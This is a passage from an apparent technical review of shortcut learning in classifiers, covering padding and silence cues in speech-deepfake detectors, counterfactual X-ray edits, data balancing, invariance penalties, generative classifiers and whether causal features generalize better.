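Rubio and colleagues argue that padding cannot erase the traces of synthesis in the voice. That is true of the sound file, but the detector may not receive the whole file, because its input is fixed at 64,600 samples, or 4.04 seconds. Four seconds of padding take up 64,000 of those samples. The researchers do not say whether they padded each recording before or after cutting it to its first 64,600 samples. If they padded first, only 37.5 milliseconds of the original sound would remain after the opening silence. If they cut first, the voice would be intact.

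The results make a complete loss of the voice unlikely. A detector that cannot tell padded fakes from padded real recordings accepts the same share of each, so its cost is at least 1. With silence before all recordings, the costs were between 0.10 and 0.52. Silence at the end of the fakes also raised RB-19's cost by 0.17, even though the beginning of the recording survives in either order in that case. Rather than rely on this reasoning, anyone who runs this kind of test can save a few of the arrays that enter the network and listen to them.

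Padding can also disturb how a model processes the remaining speech. WavLM's first layer adjusts each of its signals by an average over the whole recording, including any added zeros. Elabid and Arar padded recordings to four seconds and compared WavLM's features for the unpadded part before and after. At the fourth layer, the features changed by 31% of their average size. Marking the padding for the model reduced the change to 15%. Among trimmed recordings that needed more than three seconds of padding, the change was about 94%.

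These figures may not apply to XLS-R, which is a different model, but the same comparison would be easy to make there before attributing a loss to silence. A large change would mean that a detector trained without padding could fail on familiar speech for a reason unrelated to the shortcut. It would not prove that the evidence had become unreadable, since detectors that Elabid and Arar trained and tested on padded recordings did about as well as those without padding.

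### A model that never learned the shortcut

A good way to check for unintended damage is to apply the same alteration to a model that had no opportunity to learn the shortcut. Elabid and Arar did this by training each classifier twice, once on the original recordings and once on recordings without opening and closing silence, and testing both versions on both kinds of recording. At WavLM's fourth layer, the equal error rates were:

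| Training recordings | Original test recordings | Trimmed test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trimmed | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming the test recordings raised the first classifier's error by 6.3 percentage points and the second's by 0.6. If trimming had damaged the speech itself, both errors should have risen substantially. The result was similar at all 12 layers, where the first classifier's error rose by 5.7 to 15.7 points more than the second's.

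This control shows that the first classifier relies on something in the silent parts, but not that it relies on their length. It could instead be using the faint background noise in real silences, which may be legitimate evidence and which the second classifier also could not have learned to use.

The same kind of comparison changes the results of *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, which paired target sounds with misleading backgrounds. A model trained on birds in windy recordings had a recall of 0.889 on similar recordings and 0.713 on birds without wind. But the two tests used different bird recordings, and the windy ones seem to have been easier, because a model trained without wind also did better on them (0.845 against 0.762). Subtracting that difference reduces the apparent effect of the shortcut from 0.18 to 0.09. For applause with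 laughter, the same correction raises the effect from 0.08 to 0.17. These figures are rough, because the uncertainty in each recall is around 0.06, but they show why it is better to alter the same recording than to find another one without the artefact.

### More than one strength

If a classifier depends on silence, removing more of it should usually raise the classifier's error more. Elabid and Arar trimmed sound that was more than 40, 20 or 15 decibels quieter than the loudest part of the recording. Across layers 3 to 5, trimming only the test recordings raised the error by 6 to 10 percentage points at the 40-decibel threshold, 11 to 18 at 20 decibels and 11 to 19 at 15 decibels.

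The increase is consistent with the classifier depending on silence, but no single trimming setting isolates that dependence. The strictest setting removed more than half of a typical real recording, probably including some quiet speech. The mildest setting left some of the silence cue in place. A classifier given only the silences that remained after trimming still had an error of 33% to 36%, well below chance level. A small effect at a mild setting is therefore ambiguous on its own, and so is a large effect at a strict setting.

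The size of the effect also varied by synthesis system. When Elabid and Arar trimmed both the training and the test recordings, error on one of the 13 systems rose by 17 to 24 percentage points, while error on another fell by about one point. A detector's average loss therefore partly depends on which systems are in the test set.

### Planting a shortcut on purpose

A test that finds no dependence is convincing only if it would have found one that was there. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, planted shortcuts in ASVspoof 2019 by altering one class of recordings and not the other. Their alterations were MP3 compression, added noise, a change in loudness, blanking the non-speech parts, and μ-law, a simple telephone encoding. They retrained two detectors for each arrangement. One was a statistical model and the other was AASIST,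 a neural network. For AASIST with added noise, the equal error rates were:

| Training recordings with noise | Test recordings with noise | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 14.7% |
| Fakes | Fakes | 0.01% |
| Real ones | Fakes | 99.8% |

In the first row, the noise is an ordinary channel effect. In the second, it is a shortcut that still works, and in the third, it points to the wrong class. Missing evidence cannot explain the error rate in the third row. A detector with no evidence would be wrong about 50% of the time, so an error rate far above that means that something in the altered recordings systematically misleads the detector. Reversing a suspected association can therefore be a more informative test than removing it.

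Even an error above 50% does not prove that the detector learned a shortcut in training. When Sahidullah and colleagues trained the statistical model on unaltered recordings and then blanked the non-speech parts of only the real test recordings, its error was 87%. When they blanked only the fakes, it was 1.8%. The model may have learned from the corpus that blank passages indicate a fake, or it may have classified the blanked recordings as fake because they were unlike the real ones in its training data. Altering both classes in the same way avoids creating a new association between the alteration and the label, which is a good reason to report both versions, as Rubio and colleagues do. Blanking had little effect on AASIST, which had errors of 1.8% and 1.6%.

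Error rates do not show whether the scores of real or fake recordings moved. Sahidullah and colleagues therefore also fitted a regression to the detector's score s for each test recording:

s = μ + d·y + β_real·Δ_real + β_fake·Δ_fake + ε

Here y is 1 for a real recording and 0 for a fake, so d measures how far the detector separates the classes. Δ_real is 1 if the test recording was treated differently from the real training recordings and 0 if it was treated the same way. Δ_fake is defined the same way for the fake training recordings, and ε is the remaining error. The paper sets β_fake = β and β_real = −β, so the average gap between real and fake scores is d + 2β while the planted shortcut works and d − 2β once it is reversed.

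For AASIST with noise, d was 0.50 and β was 0.60, in units of the scores' standard deviation. The gap was therefore 1.70 with the shortcut working and −0.70 with it reversed, so reversing the shortcut made fakes look more real than real speech. With changes in loudness, d was 0.63 and β was 0.01, so the planted shortcut hardly affected the gap.

They also ran tests with only some of the recordings altered. The error often changed gradually with the share of recordings altered, which helps estimate the harm from a shortcut that fails only part of the time.

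Planting a shortcut shows what a detector can learn and what the test can detect. But this requires training a new detector, so it does not show what an existing one has learned from its own data.

One can also alter the intrinsic signal. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) imitate flaws of speech synthesis in real recordings, for instance by smoothing the spectrum, rebuilding the phase or adding artificial resonances. They use these recordings to train a separate detector for each flaw, but the recordings could also be used to test an ordinary detector. If the detector relies on synthesis traces, its "fake" scores should rise, whereas if it relies on silence, they should not change. Unchanged scores would be hard to interpret, though, because current synthesisers may leave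 different traces from the imitated ones.

### Counterfactual images

Some visual artefacts are as easy to alter as silence. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, swapped the left-right markers between two X-rays. A pacemaker is harder to remove, because somebody has to fill in the part of the chest behind it. Image generators can do this by producing a counterfactual image, which shows how the same patient's X-ray would have looked without the pacemaker.

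In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) remove pacemakers from X-ray images and compare a disease classifier's predictions on the original and edited versions. They edit the images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step. They add some noise to an X-ray, and as the model removes the noise, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the result towards an image without one. A mask, which the program updates during this process, restores the original image wherever little has changed.

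To validate the method, they trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart from three versions of the same dataset, with different shares of the patients with enlarged hearts having pacemakers:

| Patients with enlarged hearts who had a pacemaker | Average size of the change in prediction | Average fall when the pacemaker was removed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 50% (balanced) | 0.12 | −0.01 |

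The middle column shows the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, across images with a pacemaker added or removed. Editing changed the prediction by 0.12 on average even for the balanced data, where a pacemaker gave no information about the heart, so a change of that size is not a sign of a shortcut. In this column, the classifier from the 75% dataset hardly differs from the balanced one. The last column separates them clearly because it takes direction into account, so random disturbances mostly cancel out while the consistent effect of a shortcut remains.

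*ICON decomposition* (2026) uses another kind of baseline for skin-cancer classifiers. It inserts a microscope lens into some of the training images at controlled rates, then tests whether the classifiers rely on a timestamp that no training image contained. The method, which analyses the network's layers, assigned the timestamp an importance near zero, as it should. Testing for an artefact that the model has never seen is an easy way to check for false alarms.

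The bigger problem with generated images is that the edit may also change the evidence of disease. A generator can learn the same misleading correlations as a classifier, so it might shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. Weng and colleagues try to prevent this by using the mask and training the steering classifier only on patients with the disease, but they report that some edits still change more than intended.

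Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measure such side effects. They changed whether the X-ray beam appeared to enter the patient from the front or the back, then checked the edited images with separate classifiers. One classifier recognised the new direction in 99.6% of the images, but the classifier for fluid around the lungs gave the original answer in only 72.6%. Three other methods did about as well, with 71% to 76%. Some of the mismatches will be the checking classifier's own errors, which it would also make on unedited images. Even so, if a disease classifier changed its answer on these images, we could not safely attribute the change to the direction of the beam.

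Two of Xing and colleagues' other checks are useful for any kind of editor. The first runs an image through the generator without requesting an edit and measures how much the output differs from the original. The second changes an attribute, changes it back and makes the same comparison. The first check directly estimates how much the generator alone alters the image, so it is worth also recording how the disease classifier's output changes on that unedited copy.

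According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a good counterfactual image should look real and ideally change only one concept, but these demands can conflict. For example, a realistic picture of an older patient may need changes throughout the chest. *RoentMod* (2025) criticises earlier X-ray editors for inventing details and for having no radiologists check their output. It also objects to judging an editor by how much its edits change a classifier's predictions, because a radiologist might see the images differently. For shortcut testing, that measure would be circular, since an editor that accidentally erased the disease would score well.

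## Choosing a remedy that fits the diagnosis

The right remedy for a drop in accuracy depends on the cause. Suppose a developer adds noisy recordings to the training data of detector A, which relies only on the opening silence. The silences stay as they were, so A still scores 70% on a corpus where they agree with the label less often. Balancing the silences would not help detector B on a noisy line, because B does not use them.

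| What changed | Remedy | A common mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The channel, such as the scanner or codec | Train on data from the new channel, or correct the equipment | Reweighting old cases, none of which came through the new channel |
| The label frequencies | Recalibrate the probabilities or reweight the classes | Removing features that still work |
| The mix of patients or users | Add or reweight cases from the groups that were rare | Hiding group differences that really affect the label |
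| The labelling standard | Relabel a shared sample to one standard | Recalibrating, which copies the new standard whether or not it is right |
| The link between an artefact and the label | Balance, remove or penalise the artefact | Collecting more data from the same pipeline |

Training on noisy recordings can help a detector that misreads the voice traces left in them, because it can learn to read those traces correctly. If the noise has erased the traces, only a better line will help.

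Recalibration for new label frequencies is a short calculation, provided that P(X | Y) has not changed:

new odds = old odds × (new label odds / old label odds)

In the earlier medical test example, the label odds fell from 1 to 1/9, so odds of 9 to 1 after a positive result become 1 to 1.

A drop in AUC can rule this remedy out, because AUC depends only on how the scores are distributed within each class, and a change in label frequencies alone doesn't affect that. The AUC of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia detector fell at the third hospital, so a different pneumonia rate can't have been the only cause.

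Annotation shift is easy to treat wrongly, because recalibration seems to work. In the earlier example of two hospitals, a classifier trained at Hospital 1 gives X-rays with a cloudy patch a 90% chance of pneumonia. Correcting for the lower label frequency at Hospital 2 lowers this to 50%, which matches the share of such X-rays labelled pneumonia there. The fit is equally good whether pneumonia is rarer at Hospital 2 or its readers are stricter. But if the readers are stricter and miss real cases, the recalibrated classifier will miss them too, and its test score will still rise because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

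### Attributes that cause the label

Some attributes change between datasets but affect the label directly, as age affects the risk of many diseases. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (Blaas, Goliński and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should give the classifier such an attribute as an extra input instead of making the classifier ignore it.

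For example, suppose a disease affects 10% of young patients and 50% of old ones, and at any age a sign appears on the scans of 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A patient with the sign then has a 50% chance of disease if young and a 90% chance if old, at every hospital. A classifier that isn't given the patient's age has to average these. The right average is 66% at a hospital where 80% of patients are young and 87% at one where 20% are, so a classifier trained at the first hospital will underestimate the risk at the second.

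Blaas and colleagues tested this on PTB-XL, a public set of 21,837 heart recordings. They raised the share of patients over 74 in the test data from 25% to 90% and compared classifiers with and without age as an input. Adding age gave small, inconsistent gains and did not lower the AUC. A separate model predicted 64% of the variation in age from the recordings alone, so the recordings already gave the classifier without age some information about it.

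The test used a favourable kind of shift, since resampling by age leaves the risk at each age unchanged. If the attribute is only spuriously related to the label, adding it as an input can make the classifier less robust. Blaas and colleagues suggest comparing how often each label occurs at each value of the attribute in the training data and in the new setting. This check needs only labels and attributes from the new setting, and similar rates support adding the attribute.

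### When balancing works

If the diagnosis is a shortcut, the simplest remedy is to balance the data so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. Developers can do this by dropping or repeating cases, or by using the weights described earlier. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) shows that balancing works for some causal graphs but not others.

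In one experiment, the top of each digit picture was replaced with red or blue noise whose colour was associated with the label (high or low digit). Ordinary training gave 93.7% accuracy on pictures with the same association, but 71.7% when colour and label were unrelated. In the worst group (the combination of label and colour with the lowest accuracy), it was 38.0%. Balancing raised accuracy to 88.0% on the unrelated data and 83.6% in the worst group.

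Balancing failed in two variants of this experiment. In one, a green cross on the picture was also associated with the label. Balancing the noise didn't remove that association, and accuracy was only 64.7% on data with neither association. In the other, the colour depended jointly on the label and a second variable. After the researchers balanced that variable against the label, the colour still carried information about the digit, and accuracy in the worst group was zero.

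Causal prediction is a harder case for balancing. Suppose half the reviews on a site are detailed, half are positive, and the two properties are unrelated. Readers find 90% of detailed positive reviews helpful, 50% of reviews with just one of the properties, and 10% of those with neither. Tone itself has no effect. Readers find positive reviews helpful more often only because those reviews are all about books, and book buyers are more generous. Balancing tone against helpfulness gives more weight to positive reviews that readers found unhelpful, and few of those are detailed. This creates an association between tone and detail, with about 40% of positive reviews detailed in the balanced data, compared with 60% of negative ones.

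A penalty that makes the classifier's output independent of tone would therefore suit the original data but not the balanced data, where it would discard some of the evidence in the detail. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues found this pattern when predicting the helpfulness of Amazon reviews. At the same penalty strength, models trained on balanced data were less accurate across the test sets than models trained on the original data. For this kind of task, the researchers recommend using the penalty without balancing the data first.

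They also used failed remedies as evidence about the graph. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, about half of the women but only 7% of the men have blond hair. Balancing the data raised a hair-colour classifier's worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below its overall accuracy of 83.9%. Training with a penalty on the original data lowered worst-group accuracy to 14.6%. A penalty had also hurt in the digit experiment with the green cross, though it had helped in the one with the mixed colour cue, so they concluded that CelebA probably contains another artefact. It is reasonable to look for one next, but worst-group accuracy varied by about 17 points between training runs, and no other recorded attribute was clearly associated with hair colour in the balanced data.

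### Training with the implied independence

A penalty turns the independence implied by the graph into part of the training objective:

objective = prediction error + λ × dependence on the artefact

The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. A common measure of dependence is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only if they are the same. For anti-causal data, the penalty compares the classifier's outputs for different values of the artefact within each label, while for confounded causal data it compares them with all labels pooled.

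Veitch and colleagues tested both versions of the penalty. The matching one did better on the reviews with artificial suffixes. The mismatched one could also make the classifier insensitive to the suffixes, but only with very low accuracy on ordinary reviews.

In a more natural test, they predicted whether a product had the tag "Clothing" from the text of its reviews, with the sentiment of the review as the artefact. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives. Compared with training without a penalty, the unconditional penalty, which is wrong for this anti-causal task, made predictions more sensitive to the swap, while the matching penalty made them less sensitive. The matching penalty also kept accuracy steadier when the association between sentiment and label changed, but accuracy was somewhat lower on data like the training set.

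Penalties can also be too strong. On MultiNLI's sentence pairs, where negation words predict contradiction, the matching penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy. But at the highest strengths, the classifier gave every pair the same label, which reduced worst-group accuracy to zero.

Kaur and colleagues report larger gains. On their coloured digits, ordinary training reached 30.9% accuracy in the new environment, worse than guessing, while training with the right constraint reached 70.4%, close to the best possible 75%. In the small NORB photographs of toys, lighting was associated with the type of toy. Accuracy was 65.5% with ordinary training, 72.7% with the unconditional constraint, and 85.4% with the constraint conditioned on both the label and the environment. Making the wrong constraint stronger lowered accuracy to below 40%.

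These figures are optimistic because Kaur and colleagues tuned every method on validation data from the test environment. Developers who don't yet have data from the new environment can't do this, so they may not reach the same accuracies. The comparison between methods is still informative because all of them had the same advantage.

Researchers in this field have been misled before by how settings were chosen. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. They argued that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a later benchmark, also attributes many of the gains reported before the 2020 study to inconsistent evaluation.

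Makar and colleagues provide such a rule, and it doesn't need data from the new setting. They use auxiliary labels, which record the artefact in each training case but are unavailable in deployment. Their method reweights the data to make the artefact and the label independent, then adds the unconditional penalty. To choose the settings, they discard every model whose penalty on held-out training data is significantly above zero and pick the most accurate of the rest.

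They tried the method on chest X-rays after removing many of the women without pneumonia, so that sex predicted pneumonia in training. The AUCs were:

| Training | Sex predicts pneumonia as before | Sex and pneumonia unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Reweighted | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Unconditional penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Penalty within each label | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Reweighted, with unconditional penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |

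The combined method had the highest AUC after the shift, but it did not completely remove the dependence on sex. If its scores had been independent of sex within each label, the two AUCs would have been equal, but they differed by 0.10. The penalty within each label nearly closed the gap, as the graph implies it should, but its AUC was lower in both columns. Makar and colleagues suspect that dividing each small training batch by label made this penalty hard to estimate.

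In their other experiment, which used pictures of birds, randomly flipping and rotating the training images did not give the same protection. Changing the training data removes a shortcut only if the changes disrupt it, and the artefact here was the background, such as a lake, which is still recognisable after it is flipped or rotated.

### What newer methods add

A popular remedy is to match the inputs from different sources, ignoring the label. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that this often fails against shortcuts because training can align backgrounds or colours instead of the evidence for the label. Its proposed method trains the classifier for a range of plausible new distributions. With very few unlabelled examples from the new setting, it improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds (birds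 pasted onto land or water backgrounds) and 49.5% on CelebA, but by only 6.6% on coloured digits.

A causal graph can also help find the worst case for a classifier. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) presents a method that looks for a distribution that fits the graph but on which the current classifier does badly, adds data from that distribution, and retrains the classifier. In the third round of training on coloured digits, the data had opposite associations between colour and label, so colour was no longer a reliable cue.

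How much a remedy helps depends on the amount of training data. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) compared ordinary training on coloured digits with a method that discourages the network from encoding colour. With 500 training pictures, ordinary training reached 69.0% accuracy on shifted data and the method reached 74.5%. With 2,000, they reached 90.0% and 91.5%, and a model trained on grey pictures reached 93.0%. The method therefore helped more when data were scarce. More data improved ordinary training here, but it may not when the artefact predicts the label as well as the intrinsic signal does.

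### Generative classifiers

All the penalties above require someone to name the artefact first. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, propose a method that doesn't. An ordinary classifier learns P(label | input), and it can stop learning once a shortcut gives the right answers. A generative classifier learns P(input | label), which means modelling the whole input, and then chooses the label with the highest value of

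P(input | label) × P(label)

For images, they trained a diffusion model on pictures with their labels. To classify a picture, they added noise, had the model remove the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they put a marker for the label at the start and chose the label that made the words most probable.

They tuned every model using only data like the training set. The table gives accuracy on such data ("familiar") and on the shifted data or the worst group ("hard"):

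| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, hard | Generative, familiar | Generative, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers had the best hard accuracy on all five datasets. But on CelebA, ordinary training with balanced classes reached 68.9%, almost the same. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers' hard accuracy was about what would be expected of an ordinary classifier with the same familiar accuracy, so part of the gain may come from being better at the task in general. On CivilComments, accuracy on the worst group improved, but familiar accuracy fell by almost 11 points.

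In theory, modelling the whole input does not remove a shortcut. P(input | label) and P(label) together determine P(label | input), so with perfect models, a generative classifier and an ordinary one would give the same answers and use every informative cue. The generative classifier's advantage must come from what each learns from limited data. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied this in a simulation with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noisy ones. When the core feature was very consistent, a simple generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, while an ordinary one needed thousands. When the core feature was four times as variable, the generative method did worse on both familiar and shifted data.

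This suggests trying a generative classifier when the intrinsic signal is more consistent than the likely artefacts. In the invented speech corpus, the silence and the voice trace are equally reliable, so nothing would lead a generative detector to favour the voice. Diffusion classifiers must also process each image many times for every possible label, which Li, Kumar and Pathak consider too much computation to be practical. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a related method that keeps information specific to each source but shuffles the network units that carry spurious correlations.

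### The case for keeping every feature

Training only on causes of the label seems natural if causal relations are more stable than other associations, and a theorem supports the idea. It applies when the model has all the direct causes of the label and the new data differ only because something has changed the features. The relation between the causes and the label then stays the same, and a model based on the causes has the smallest possible worst-case error, however large the changes are.

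Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested how useful this is in practice. They collected 16 prediction tasks on tables of data about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with a natural division into domains. Using published research and advice from a doctor, they sorted the features of each task into groups. For predicting diabetes:

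- Causal features almost certainly affect the label, and the reverse is hard to argue. Examples are education and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features also include those that may affect the label or run in both directions, such as obesity and exercise.
- Anti-causal features are effects of the label, such as high blood pressure.

They then trained many kinds of model on each group of features and on all features together, tuned them on data from the training domains, and tested them on the new domain. The main results come from 42,000 models.

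Models with all the features had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the old and the new domains in all 16 tasks. Models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with only the causal features came last. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between domains either, and in seven tasks the drop was significantly smaller with all the features. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. Training methods meant to find causal relations, such as invariant risk minimisation, did no better than ordinary models with the arguably causal features.

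This is strong evidence against discarding a feature just because it is not a cause of the label. The theorem still holds, but these tasks seem either not to meet its conditions or not to need the guarantee it provides.

The new domains may not have differed enough. The theorem's guarantee covers arbitrarily large changes, but ordinary changes may be mild. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other, and it uses every informative feature.

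In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of popular benchmarks. Ordinary training often performs best on these, which they attribute to test data that contain no harmful change in the spurious correlations. Averages can also hide failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets and found coherent subsets where better accuracy on familiar data no longer goes with better accuracy on new data. These replies explain how a benchmark could miss the harm from shortcuts, but they do not show that causal features would have performed better on Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks.

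The causal groups were also incomplete. For predicting deaths in hospital, the researchers chose 5 causal features out of 7,491. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The theorem requires all the direct causes. If one is missing, the relation between the remaining causes and the label can change between domains. This happened in the earlier example, where the classifier was not given the patient's age. When a cause is missing, a non-causal feature may help by standing in for it, as high blood pressure might for diet if a survey did not record it. Nastl and Hardt checked that moving single features between groups did not change their conclusion, but this check does not help if many causes were never measured.

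Causal relations can differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller classes, which improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California. Their one exception to the rule of using all features also suggests this. In a task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, removing the skill that the question tested improved accuracy in the new domain, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause.

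The study is less informative about artefacts in images and sound. In anti-causal tasks such as detecting fake speech, a rule allowing only causes of the label would remove the voice trace along with the silence. The gain from anti-causal features is what we would expect if many of them are legitimate evidence, but it is not a reason for a detector to use an opening silence that is known to change between corpora.

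### What a non-causal feature is worth

Whether to keep a feature depends on how much accuracy it adds while its association with the label holds, how much it costs when the association fails, and how likely failure is. If it adds g points, costs l points, and fails with probability p, keeping it improves the expected accuracy when

p < g / (g + l)

In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model that used only shape was about 85% accurate whatever happened to colour. An ordinary model, trained on data where colour agreed with the label 98% of the time, was about 99% accurate, but its accuracy fell to 14% when the association reversed. Using colour therefore raised accuracy by 14 points or lowered it by 71, so it improves average accuracy only if the chance of a reversal is below about one in six.

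Associations usually weaken instead of reversing. The ordinary model's accuracy averages over cases where colour agrees with the label and cases where it doesn't, so it falls linearly with agreement. It drops to 85% when colour agrees with the label a little over 80% of the time. If agreement is likely to stay above that, the colour is worth keeping. But average accuracy may be the wrong standard if the errors would be dangerous or fall mainly on one group of patients.

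To estimate g, we can train a second model without the feature and compare the two on familiar data. Sometimes the difference is close to zero because the intrinsic signal is sufficient, and then there is little reason to risk keeping the feature. In other cases, removing the feature substantially increases error. The error of Elabid and Arar's classifier roughly quadrupled when it was trained and tested on speech with the silence trimmed. But silence indicates real speech in one corpus and fake speech in another, so the association is unstable, and trimming the silence is probably worth the higher error.

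A penalty may remove more than the artefact. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant classifier cannot use any part of the input that the artefact affects, even if that part is useful everywhere. For a helpfulness classifier, that includes the extra detail in enthusiastic reviews. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) warns that some invariant models are too conservative and perform poorly compared with the best model that uses all the features.

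The probability of failure is the hardest of the three to estimate. Measuring the association in several hospitals, corpora or periods shows roughly how much it varies, but a handful of sources is weak evidence about the next one, and knowing how the association arose is often more informative. A marker that depends on a biological process will probably stay predictive longer than one that depends on a technician's habit. If labelled cases continue to arrive from the new setting, developers can keep a moderately stable feature, check its association with the label regularly, and retrain when agreement approaches the break-even point.
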